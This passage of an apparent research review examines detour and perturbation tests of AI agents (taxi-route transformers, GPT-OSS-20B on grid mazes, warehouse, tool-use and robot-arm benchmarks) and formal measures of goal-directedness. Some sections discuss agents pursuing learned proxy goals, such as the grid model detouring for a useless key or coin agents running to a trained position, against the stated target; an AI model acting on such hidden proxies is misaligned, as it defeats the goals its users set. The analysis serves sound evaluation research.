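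A single forced turn was no more harmful than one of the model's own turns, since the position signal changed about as much after either. Repeated forced turns did the damage, because the lowest-ranked turn almost always leads away from the destination. After 60 moves, the taxi was still a median of about 30 moves away. In 32.3 per cent of all moments in the detour rides, the taxi had made at least 40 moves and had at least 20 to go, compared with 0.4 per cent of moments in rides like those in training. The position signal weakened on these long, unlikely rides.

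In 49.0 per cent of the illegal moves, the true intersection's signal was so weak that an unrelated intersection's pattern was the most active. In another 32.7 per cent, the most active pattern belonged to a wrong intersection whose pattern resembled the true one's. Strengthening the true signal or removing the noise made illegal moves less likely in every type of failure, while random edits of the same size had little effect.

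The researchers then ran the tests again, adding the pattern for the true intersection after every move.

| Test | Original model | True position added after every move |
|---|---|---|
| Long rides without forced turns that stay on real streets | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour rides that reach the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The edit reduced the share of detour rides that failed by only about a quarter, from 36.9 to 28.1 per cent. This is good evidence that poor tracking of position causes some of the failures, but the experiment doesn't show that lost position causes most of them. A better repair might have helped more, since this one was a simple edit at a single layer.

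Some rides end in the wrong place for another reason. The model has one internal signal for having arrived and another that, late in a ride, makes it likely to stop while the destination is still far away. On long rides without forced turns, the arrival signal was active at 93 per cent of correct stops, but at the end of only 13 per cent of rides that stopped in the wrong place or reached the length limit. So in most of those cases the model hadn't mistaken the place for its destination. An observer who saw only a legal route to the wrong corner could easily conclude that the model had been trying to get there.

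### What remains of the original inference

Beckmann and colleagues' results undermine the compression score as a measure of the random-walk model's map. They inspected 146 pairs of routes that met at the same intersection, and could correctly identify that intersection from the model's activations after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. In another experiment, they kept the two routes fixed and moved only the destination. The score fell from 0.983 for the nearest destinations to 0.167 for the farthest, so it seems to measure mainly how difficult the rest of the ride is.

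The original inference holds up better for the other two models. The classifiers that predicted where each street leads were right for only 23.5 per cent of moves in the shortest-path model and 12.2 per cent in the noisy-path model. Both models had a working goal compass, but in the hardest detour setting they reached the destination in only 0.0 and 0.2 per cent of rides. The method still matters here, because in a separate experiment on the shortest-path model, the averaging method identified the current position 53.9 per cent of the time and a trained classifier 92.3 per cent. The model contains the information, but perhaps not in a form that it can use reliably.

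The random-walk models' weakness at 75 per cent random detours was partly a result of stopping training early. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained smaller models on the random walks for six passes through the data, where Vafa and colleagues had used one. At that detour rate, their standard model produced valid routes 85 per cent of the time, against 74 per cent for the original. Models that also learned to predict either several turns ahead or their own next internal state reached 95 per cent.

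Beckmann and colleagues found that the smaller standard model reached the destination more often than the large one in the hardest setting (77.5 against 63.1 per cent), although its map was no better and by some measures worse. The smaller model lost track of its position on 0.56 per cent of steps, and the large one on 1.52 per cent. They also trained their own model of the smaller size and tested it during training. After 1,500 updates, it knew the legal turns at 87 per cent of intersections and had a compass accurate to about 25 degrees. But they could reliably identify its position at only 8.8 per cent of intersections, and it completed 4.0 per cent of detour rides. After 300,000 updates, when they could identify almost every position, it completed 77.0 per cent.

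### Four sources of a failed detour

An agent can fail a detour test for at least four reasons, and its behaviour alone doesn't reveal which of them applies.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Map | The stored connections are missing, wrong or out of date | A successor representation after a passage closes |
| Localization | The map is right, but the agent has lost its place on it | The random-walk model's illegal turns |
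| Goal representation | The agent can follow routes but has lost the direction or identity of its target | The random-walk model without its compass |
| Route length | The detour is longer, or leaves the target farther away, than in training | The Sokoban network whose plans fade on large boards |

These sources of failure can act together. In the taxi model, unfamiliar route lengths hurt performance largely by weakening the position signal. The Sokoban network's input shows the player's position at every step, so the network doesn't lose its place, but it still fails on long routes.

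An experimenter can still narrow down the possible explanations without looking inside the model, for example by including undisturbed routes as long as the detours. The random-walk model made illegal turns on 8.5 per cent of long rides even without any forced turns, so some of its failures on detours come from distance alone.

Another test is to interrupt a failing ride and give the model a new input with the taxi's current intersection as the origin and the same destination. This restores the position and resets the length of the ride but leaves the map and the goal representation unchanged. If the model now succeeds, it had lost its place or the ride had become longer than it was used to. If it still fails from a short distance away, the map or the goal representation is more likely to be at fault.

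Localization matters more for agents that track their position in memory, such as the blind agents in unfamiliar houses, than for the cheese-seeking mouse and the coin agents, whose input shows their surroundings at every step. If an agent that relies on memory fails to reach a proxy goal after an experimenter closes a door, it may still be pursuing that goal, but with a wrong estimate of its own position.

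### A destination in the input

The taxi models differ from agents with proxy goals because the destination is the second item in their input. An experimenter knows which place counts as success and can change it by changing one word. With the mouse, researchers had to infer the target from where it went, so a failure to arrive could also mean that the mouse had been heading somewhere else.

Training also did not reward the taxi models for reaching the destination. They learned to predict the text of routes, and in the random-walk data the destination was the place where the walk ended. The random-walk model tends to reach it as a by-product of good prediction, so it wanders and often passes the destination before it stops.

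Changing the compass can give the model a wrong target. Beckmann and colleagues held the compass north or south for 12 moves, and the taxi followed the false bearing while the destination in its input stayed the same. They didn't force turns during these rides, so they didn't test whether the taxi returns to the false heading after a displacement. But because they reset the compass at every move, a return would show only that the compass still controls the turns. An agent that had learned a wrong target would have to maintain it without these resets.

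## Agents that are told their goal, when the route or target changes, 2023–2026

Unlike the taxi models, language-model agents and some robots are trained to follow written instructions. An experimenter can therefore name a target, block the way to it and count how often the agent arrives.

That count measures competence in pursuing a stated goal. If an agent gets round a wall to the square named in its prompt, the prompt is enough to explain why it headed there. If it fails, it may have had a wrong map, lost track of its own position or the target's, or faced too long a route, as in the taxi tests. Neither result reveals much about a goal acquired in training. Such a goal would show only where it conflicts with the instruction, for example if the agent goes out of its way for an object it has no stated reason to want, or reaches for the place where the target used to be.

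### A language model among walls

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025, on grids 7 to 15 cells wide. The prompt contained the whole grid as text, and the model reasoned before choosing each step. Wall density ranged from 0, an open floor, to 1, a maze without loops. The researchers generated ten random grids for each combination of size and density and ran the model ten times on each grid. They stopped each run after 1.5 times the number of steps in the shortest route.

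Their main measure is the share of moves that lie on a shortest route. For a run τ of T moves it is

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\tau)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbf{1}\left[a_t\in\pi^*(s_t)\right],$$

where π*(s) is the set of moves that begin a shortest route from s, and the bracket counts 1 for a move in that set and 0 for any other.

The step limit allows few errors. On a grid, each move brings the agent one step closer to the target, takes it one step farther away or fails because it hits a wall. If the shortest route has L steps, the agent can waste only L/2. A collision wastes one step, and a backward step wastes two because the agent has to undo it. If all its errors are backward steps, the agent must get at least five moves in six (83 per cent) right to arrive in time. If they are all collisions, two in three are enough.

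| Wall density | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves on a shortest route | 100.0% | 94.5% | 88.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% | 66.6% |
| Wrong moves that were right on the decoded map | No wrong moves | 88.4% | 82.4% | 49.6% | 47.8% | 37.4% |

In the loop-free mazes, a run with average accuracy would run out of steps almost regardless of which errors it made. Accuracy also fell with size, from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest. The walls did not move during a run and the model's input included all of them, so this experiment tested finding a way round barriers but not replanning.

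The second row of the table comes from an attempt to explain the errors. The researchers trained a small network to read from the model's activations what each cell contained. The map it produced was right for about 70 per cent of cells. On average, it placed the agent and the target within two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at showing walls. An average of 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on this map, so many errors are consistent with the model steadily pursuing the stated target using an inaccurate map.

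That percentage probably overstates the case. When a grid has few walls, two of the four possible moves are often on a shortest route, so a wrong move has a fair chance of being right on a slightly different map. The researchers also copied in activations from grids where the agent or the target had moved. This changed the model's choices only when they edited every layer at once, so it is unclear whether the model uses the map they decoded.

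They then reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it or swapped the start and the target. These changes preserve the length of the best route, and over 300 pairs of grids none made a significant difference to any measure. The coin agents, which ran right wherever the coin was, would have done badly on a reflected level. GPT-OSS-20B evidently has no directional habit that strong, but this test could miss a weaker one. If starts and targets were placed at random, a slight bias to the right would help on some grids and hurt on others, and the differences would largely cancel out.

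The model struggled much more when fog hid the cells it had not yet come near. It ran into walls, retraced its path needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already uncovered. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model from late 2025, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. Its written reasoning was almost entirely about the next step, with very little about past moves. Arghal and colleagues give no success rates for these trials, and newer models may do better.

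### A key that opens nothing

In other grids, a locked door stood between the agent and the target, and the prompt explained what keys and doors do. The model fetched the key and reached the target in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 of 100 runs. About 3 per cent of its moves were off the shortest route, and 75 per cent of those went towards the key.

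They also built a grid with two equally short routes to the target and put a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the target in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent on the same grid without the key. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size with about 100 runs of each.

Chance also accounts for part of the apparent attraction. About half of all possible moves on an open grid bring an agent closer to any given object, so the 75 per cent should be compared with about 50 per cent. If two routes were equally good and the key lay on one of them, an agent with no interest in the key would still pick it up about half the time, or more often if it favoured that route for another reason. Arghal and colleagues report how much the paths with and without the key overlapped, but not how often the model took that route when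 the key was absent. The evidence therefore suggests, but does not establish, a modest pull towards the key.

The key is the closest thing in these studies to a learned proxy. The prompt gave GPT-OSS-20B a target, but the model sometimes spent moves on a key that did nothing to help it reach that target. The researchers conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't always suppress this association. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on keys and chests also collected keys it couldn't use, but it had earned its reward by using keys in that same game. Nobody has traced GPT-OSS-20B's behavior to a particular part of its training. The prompt may also have contributed by explaining keys at all, which an experimenter could check by replacing the key with an object that has no such associations.

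The model never had to get round an obstacle to reach the useless key. An experimenter could test whether it would by putting the key in a side room with the nearest entrance closed and a longer way in left open. If the model took the longer way, it would be pursuing the key, not only drifting towards it. If it stopped at the closed entrance, an obstacle would be enough to keep the key from distracting it from its stated goal.

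### Streets that close during a journey

*UrbanGround* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a simulation of Hong Kong built from the city's official 3D maps. The agent has a first-person view and can open a map that shows its position but does not compute a route. It has 150 actions, and each movement lasts at most two seconds. In the road-closure task, a stretch of footpath closes after the agent has set off. One message announces the closure, and the map continues to mark it. Human testers completed every task within the same action limit.

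The researchers tested twelve models released between late 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3. Ten never reached the destination after a closure. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3, each succeeded in 3.3 per cent of runs, which is probably one run in 30, judging by the percentages. The share of runs that respected the closure ranged from 10 per cent for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 46.7 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

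These results provide almost no evidence about replanning, because the same models succeeded in only 0 to 5 per cent of long journeys when every street stayed open, which left little room for a closure to lower the score. The rate of respecting the closure is also hard to interpret, since an agent that gets lost before reaching the closed footpath counts as respecting it. On short journeys to a visible destination, success ranged from 15 to 81.3 per cent, so a closure on a short journey would be a better test of the stronger models.

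Recordings of GPT-5.5 on the long open journeys show that it could make local detours, but not reliably, and that it often lost progress towards the destination. In 67.5 per cent of runs it had cut the distance by at least a fifth at its closest point, but only 33.8 per cent of runs still had that gain at the end. In one run a hedge blocked the way, and the agent found the official ramp and crossed a footbridge. In another it set off straight across a road towards the destination, met an obstacle in the middle and kept trying to walk forward.

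### Blocked aisles and outdated directions

In *MemTransfer*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in a simulated warehouse. An agent had to find items in 100 tasks, each with a limit of 200 steps. It received its position, its heading and a camera view but no map. Before the test, the researchers stored four successful demonstrations of each task in one of several forms, along with the agent's last six steps. They then blocked a passage that lay on both the best route and at least one demonstrated route, but always left another route open.

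The follow rate measured how often the agent tried to enter a blocked cell, and the recovery rate measured how often it completed the task after trying. All runs used Intern-S2-Preview-397B with reasoning switched off.

| What the agent had from earlier runs | Success, passage open | Success, passage blocked | Follow rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.3% | 10.0% | 64.7% | 11.8% |
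| Whole demonstrations | 48.0% | 28.0% | 71.0% | 30.5% |
| Written summary of places and routes | 44.0% | 17.3% | 80.3% | 15.3% |
| General advice on navigation | 17.0% | 4.3% | 59.0% | 6.3% |
| The part of a demonstration that matched the current view | 66.0% | 37.0% | 63.3% | 29.6% |

The agent with no demonstrations tried the blocked passage nearly two times in three, probably because the passage was on an obvious way to the items. A high follow rate is therefore not enough to show a habit of repeating the old route. Only the written summary raised the rate much, by about 16 percentage points, so outdated memory explains a fairly small part of the attempts.

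The recovery rate depends on both the ability to reroute and the ability to finish the task. Judging by the figures, runs with whole demonstrations that never tried the blocked passage succeeded only about 22 per cent of the time, less often than those that did try it. Many of those agents had presumably got lost elsewhere. On the simplest tasks, which required finding one item, success with whole demonstrations fell only from 85 to 72 per cent when the passage closed, so the agent could often cope with a block when the rest of the task was easy. A model with its reasoning switched on might do better.

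Directions in words can also go out of date. In vision-and-language navigation, instructions typically describe a route through a building, and the agent follows it by matching the words to what its camera records. *Navigating Beyond Instructions* (Hong, 2024) added obstructions such as closed doors and moved objects to a standard set of these tasks. An obstruction makes part of the instruction false, so the agent has to work out where the route was leading and get there another way. This distinguishes agents that follow the directions step by step from agents that use them to identify a destination.

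Hong also trained agents on obstructed routes, using a curriculum and a virtual graph of the building. These agents maintained their performance on clear routes and did substantially better than other agents on obstructed ones. Because they trained on obstructions, the result shows that agents can learn to handle them, but not that agents trained only on clear routes would replan.

### Tool calls as a route

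A detour can also be a change in the sequence of software tools an agent uses. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) gave language models travel-planning tasks that require a sequence of tools, for example to search for hotels, filter them and choose one. Some tools perform one step and others combine several, so many sequences lead to the same answer. Each tool has a price, and the model has to find the cheapest sequence.

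The researchers disrupted the task by banning a tool, changing the customer's preferences, changing the prices or removing some of the combined tools. The correct answer always remained reachable. They measured how often a model's sequence exactly matched the cheapest one. Without disruptions, GPT-5 matched it in 95.5 per cent of five-step tasks and 74.8 per cent of eight-step tasks.

Banning a tool lowered the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points. Changing prices lowered GPT-5's score by about 20 points and Gemini's by almost 40, and in the hardest price-change setting GPT-5 matched the cheapest tool sequence only 34.9 per cent of the time. Price changes lowered scores more even though they altered the best sequence less, by an average of 0.378 compared with 0.538 for bans, on a scale from 0 (the same sequence) to 1 (a completely different one).

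A message announces a ban, but nothing alerts the model to new prices. The models therefore seem to have been worse at detecting a better route than at leaving a closed one. Sutton's Dyna-Q had the same weakness and never found the new shortcut in its maze.

Exact matching counts a correct answer as a failure if the model did not take the cheapest path to it. In the undisturbed five-step tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B gave the right answer 82.9 per cent of the time but took the cheapest path only 17.3 per cent of the time. The drops after a disruption therefore show that models overspent, but not necessarily that they stopped pursuing the goal. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

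### The program around the model

An agent's response to a blocked route also depends on its harness, the program that controls what the model receives, when it plans and what happens after an error. In *EMHO*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) left two Qwen models unchanged and had an automated optimiser revise their harness over ten rounds, using records of earlier runs. Under one of the resulting rules, when a move is blocked, the harness discards the rest of the plan, avoids that direction and has the model plan again from the new view.

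Success on simulated navigation tasks that the optimiser had not used rose from 48.7 to 56.7 per cent for the smaller model and from 66.0 to 75.3 per cent for the larger one. These gains are somewhat inflated because each final figure is the best score from any round. They also reflect all the changes to the harness, not just the rule for blocked moves.

An agent that keeps pushing against a wall may be carrying out an old plan that its harness never cancelled, even if the model could have found another way. A reactive rule in the harness can also get an agent past the wall without any planning by the model. A detour test of a language-model agent measures the model and the harness together, so a comparison between models needs the same harness for each.

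### Robot arms and moved objects

Vision-language-action models control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, such as putting a bottle in a basket, whose test scenes are almost identical to its training scenes. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the scenes and tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, three models that all scored above 90 per cent on the original tasks.

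When researchers moved the objects, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero, while π0.5 kept a success rate of 38 per cent on one group of tasks. One instruction was to put salad dressing in the basket. When the researchers replaced the dressing with a tin of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing and left its place empty, the arm still closed where the bottle usually stood. It made almost the same movement when the instruction was a string of meaningless letters. In such cases the instruction had little influence on the arm, so the test measured what the model had learned in training more than its ability to pursue a stated goal.

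Nobody seems to have counted how often the arm repeats the learned movement after the object has moved. Zhou and colleagues write that even small shifts sent it towards the old location, but they support this with examples, not counts. If the object has moved far enough, an arm that goes to the old place will miss it, so the failure rate gives an upper limit on how often this happens. That rate also includes arms that reached for the right place and fumbled.

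Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, measured how success falls with distance. They moved the object along one axis of the table and ran π0.5 and their own model on 200 episodes at each distance.

| Position of the object | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 100% | 96.5% |
| Moved 7 cm | 91.0% | 98.0% |
| Moved 14 cm | 59.5% | 88.0% |
| Moved 21 cm | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| Moved 28 cm | 10.5% | 86.5% |
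| Moved 35 cm | 0% | 44.5% |
| Swapped with another object | 19.5% | 96.5% |

At 28 cm, π0.5 repeated the learned movement in at most 89.5 per cent of episodes. At 35 cm, the object was out of the arm's reach in half the episodes, and RageVLA succeeded in 83 per cent of the others.

The swap moves the target object and puts another object in its old place. *APT* (2026) describes this as a test of whether a model uses the instruction to find its target. Recording which object the arm picked up would give the missing count of how often it repeated its learned movement, because that movement would lead it to the wrong object.

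RageVLA differs from π0.5 in two ways. Singh and Kanjilal trained it on about 133,000 demonstrations with objects in new positions, and a separate part of the system gives it a list of the objects and their locations. When they shuffled the listed locations but left the camera images alone, success in the original layouts fell from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent, so the model was relying on the listed locations. Because they changed the training data and the input together, they can't tell how much each contributed. More varied training levels had a similar effect on the coin agents.

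Another LIBERO-PRO test changes the goal, for instance by naming a different object in the same scene. π0.5 scores 1 per cent in the benchmark's published table. Singh and Kanjilal found that the benchmark's usual software takes the instruction from a file name that the test never updates, so it may give a model the old instruction and then score it on the new goal. They cite a separate run in which π0.5 received the new instruction and scored 26 per cent. RageVLA scored 52 per cent. Models may therefore appear to ignore instructions partly because they never received the right ones.

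At least one kind of system now handles moved objects well. Singh and Kanjilal report that ASPIRE, in which a language model writes and debugs a control program for each task, nearly always succeeds on the moved-object and changed-goal tests with its strongest model. The comparison with the other models is only approximate, because ASPIRE uses extra sensor data and different layouts, and writing a program can take about an hour and cost $12 to $18.

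These robot experiments are perturbation tests, since none of them puts a barrier in the arm's way. On a clear table, an arm replaying a stored movement and an arm steering towards a remembered location would both close on empty air. An experimenter could distinguish them by placing a box between the arm and the target's old location, with room to reach round it. An arm replaying a stored movement would hit the box, whereas an arm that went round it to the empty spot would be pursuing the wrong target.

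## Whether a goal predicts more than a learned rule, 2018–2026

If a robot arm went round a box to close on an empty spot, one observer might say its goal was to reach the spot, while another might describe a rule, such as "move towards this spot and keep clear of solid objects". Similarly, the two sides in the dispute over the coin agents and the cheese-seeking mouse agree on what the agents did but disagree about which description will still be right when someone adds a wall.

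### The case for goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do, which he called stances. An observer taking the physical stance predicts from the thing's composition and the laws of physics. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it would believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

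*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses three kinds of system to show when describing a system by its goal helps. Physics predicts a falling stone better, because a goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain the curve of its path. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. A goal is more useful for describing AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without searching ahead, because a mechanical description is mostly a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is a few words.

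The case for goals rests on compression, meaning that a short description accounts for a lot of behaviour and keeps doing so in new situations. It doesn't depend on showing that an agent plans, so it can apply to the Go network, which may be entirely reactive. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. Describing the bear this way helps an observer anticipate what bears will do as the climate changes. Similarly, "it goes to the top right corner" predicts a mouse's route through new mazes.

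A detour test can show only whether describing a system as having goals is useful for predicting its behavior. Writers disagree about whether good predictions show that the system really has goals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the intentional stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about a system's real nature. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that, if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of such a description is good evidence that the system really is an intentional agent.

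### The case for rules

A trained network maps pictures to moves, so running it on a new maze predicts its next move perfectly without reference to a goal. But that is useless as a summary. The rule view needs a shorter description of what the network responds to and how it extrapolates, such as the formula that predicted from three distances whether the mouse would reach the cheese.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) point out that biologists have explained apparently goal-directed behaviour in flatworms and bacteria through mechanisms, without appealing to intentions. They also note that early descriptions of organisms in human terms often obscured those mechanisms.

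In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the rule view. A language model wrote many short Python programs that might have produced an agent's observed moves. The researchers weighted each program by how well it fitted those moves and used the weighted set to predict the agent's next move. One rival method inferred the agent's beliefs and goals and then predicted the action they would lead to. In a grid world and a simulator of household robots, the programs beat the rival methods by as much as 50 per cent. They also predicted the moves of human players in the grid world about as well as other people did.

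The grid world favoured programs, because its ten kinds of agent were hand-written programs. This can't explain all of the result, since the household agents were language models and the players were people. But a program can also contain a goal. Some of the hand-written agents used A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, to reach every green block, and a program that finds the shortest route to a green block describes a goal in code. So the experiment is good evidence that an observer often doesn't need a full account of an agent's beliefs and desires, but weak evidence that the observer doesn't need to know its targets.

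### Descriptions that fit everything

Without limits on which goals or rules are allowed, any behaviour can be described as pursuing a goal or following a rule. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that every deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, since its goal can be defined as doing exactly what it does. Orseau and colleagues note that a rule can imitate any goal-seeking agent if it includes the procedure for working out the best action, which adds at most that procedure's length to the rule.

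A fair comparison has to restrict what counts as a goal and what counts as a rule. A goal should specify a place or an object, not the agent's own moves. A rule should map what the agent observes to a move without comparing route lengths.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the two stances into probabilities. They call a system a device if the observer describes it by a fixed policy, and an agent if the observer describes it by a goal that it mostly acts to achieve. Let τ be the path the system took. Langosco and colleagues write the two probabilities of this path as

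$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first is an average over possible reward functions R, and the second is an average over possible fixed policies d. The weights η add up to 1 in each sum, so a large set of candidates has to spread its weight thinly. If the observer considers agents and devices equally likely beforehand, then

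$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

In Orseau and colleagues' grid world, a device responds only to its last move and whether the cell in front of it is a wall, empty or one of four coloured balloons. That makes 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ possible fixed rules. An agent heads for one of the balloons. Both the device and agent models allow for mistakes. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability, so a lower number means a better prediction.

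| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The wall-following path counts as a device's behavior, which is useful because a wall-follower can get around many obstacles. The inefficient path to a balloon counts as an agent's because few simple rules would have led to that balloon.

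The result for the path with two targets depends on whether the observer allows agents to change goals. The score of 30.30 comes from a model whose agents occasionally do. When the agents had to keep one goal throughout, the score was 92.14, and the device model predicted the path better than the agent model did.

### The scores for a proxy goal

Langosco and colleagues used this method to get the probabilities they reported, 0.9999 for a path to the target's old position and 0.07 for a capability failure. They scored paths from a program they wrote, not their trained networks. The program generated four types of path on a 20-by-20 grid, designed to resemble what different policies would do.

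| Type of path | Agent | Device | Published probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the target in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Target moved, shortest route to the old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves, unless the path meets the memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Target moved, shortest route to the new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The logarithms convert directly into probabilities. For the path to the old position, the difference is 15.9, so the odds in favour of an agent are e¹⁵·⁹, or about 8 million to one. For the capability failure, the difference is 3 in favour of a device, which gives

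$$\frac{1}{1+e^{72-69}}\approx 0.05.$$

The published 0.0674 corresponds to a difference of 2.63. Rounding could explain why this is not 3, because two scores that round to 72 and 69 can differ by anything from 2 to 4.

Fifty random choices among four moves have a negative log probability of 50 ln 4, or about 69.3, which is close to the device score. The device model apparently did no better than guessing, and the agent model did slightly worse, so the low probability for the capability failure doesn't mean that a learned rule explained the path.

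The scores for the path to the old position show how a goal compresses behaviour. Specifying one square out of at most 400 takes no more than ln 400, or about 6 nats. Guessing each move takes ln 4, or about 1.4 nats, per move. If the goal determines every move, it therefore gives a shorter description than guessing after five moves. It takes more moves on open ground, where two moves are often equally good.

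But the comparison favoured the goal model, which could use the agent's position and the layout of the grid, while the device could use only the agent's last move and the cell it faced. A table of the agent's usual move from each square, filled in from earlier paths, would have predicted the routes to the old position just as well. These tests moved the starting square and the target but added no obstacles. If a new wall blocked the route, the table would predict that the agent pushes against it, and the goal model would predict that the agent goes round it.

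### Ten rerouted paths

Suppose an experimenter adds a new wall to each of ten mazes and records the agent's path through each one. Beforehand, the goal model and the rule model each assign a probability to every possible path. The log-likelihood advantage is the sum, over the ten recorded paths, of the logarithm of the ratio of the goal model's probability to the rule model's. The table shows three cases with invented numbers.

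| Probabilities given to the paths taken (invented) | Advantage of the goal model | Odds if the two models were equally likely before |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 0.8 and rule 0.4 on all ten | 10 ln 2 ≈ 6.9 | 1,024 to 1 |
| Goal 0.8 and rule 0.75 on all ten | 0.6 | 1.9 to 1 |
| Goal 0.8 on nine and 0.01 on one, rule 0.4 on all ten | 2.5 | 13 to 1 |

The first two cases differ only in the quality of the rule, but the same ten paths give overwhelming evidence for a goal over a weak rule and almost none over a good one. Comparing the goal only with "always move right" therefore shows little. In the last case, one wrong prediction made with high confidence removes most of the goal model's advantage. The odds also hold only if the ten results are independent, which is doubtful if all ten walls have the same shape.

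Both models have to be final before anyone places the walls. Otherwise, if the agent stops in a pocket, someone who favors the goal model can say that the agent changed its target, and someone who favors the rule model can add an exception for pockets. These changes improve the fit to the ten paths without making the eleventh easier to predict. The experimenter should estimate any adjustable number, such as how often the agent makes a random move, from mazes without the new walls, and should choose the walls before seeing how the agent responds to any of them.

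Brown and Young ran a similar test with objects in place of walls. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes of 8 by 8 cells, then gave each agent a choice between two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects. They gave each object a score s for each agent and predicted the choice by

$$P(\text{A over B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

The scores were fitted on three-quarters of the pairs. In the remaining pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often 89.73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is good evidence that the scores compress the agent's preferences, because 24 scores replaced 276 separate preferences, and nothing in training required those preferences to be consistent.

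A defender of rules could reply that each object attracts the network to a fixed degree. Brown and Young's second model, inspired by theories of associative learning in animals, gives this some support. It predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, using a few numbers that change during training, and it also worked for kinds of training sequence they had not fitted it to. They describe these numbers as explaining the agent's goals, but the numbers work much like Hull's habit strengths. The experiment didn't involve new kinds of obstacle, so it can't show which description would better predict a detour.

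### Measures of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues developed a measure that doesn't require a list of rival rules. It asks how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing. For every level of success at the goal, they take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible, so that the policy assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of skill. Let Π be the set of these policies. The measure is

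$$\mathrm{MEG}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D\left(\log\pi'(D\mid o_D)-\log\frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right],$$

where D is each decision, o is what the system observes when making it, and n is the number of options.

In their example, a mouse stands between two places where cheese might be and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best matching policy predicts each move with an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible, and so does one that always runs away from it, because its moves are just as predictable from the cheese's location.

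MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure on a grid where the rewarded region covered between one and four squares. An agent that played perfectly scored lower as the region grew, because more policies would do well by accident. By the same reasoning, reaching a corner across an open floor is weaker evidence of a goal than reaching it through a difficult maze.

The measure doesn't show whether a goal predicts behaviour better than a learned rule, because it compares the goal only with guessing. The coin agent would score highly for the goal of reaching the right-hand end even if it followed a rule of moving right. The score also describes behaviour only in the situations researchers observe. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing a system's situation might separate true goals from ones that only fitted its earlier behaviour, but they leave this to future work. A detour test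 is one way to make such a change.

A low score may also mean that a system lacks skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a system uses the skill it has:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{capable}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

Here R is performance on the task, "random" is a policy that acts at random, and "capable" is the best result the system's own abilities allow. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest two-block tower it could, using noisy height measurements that it could repeat. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model estimated a single block's height, then simulated the towers it could have built with that accuracy.

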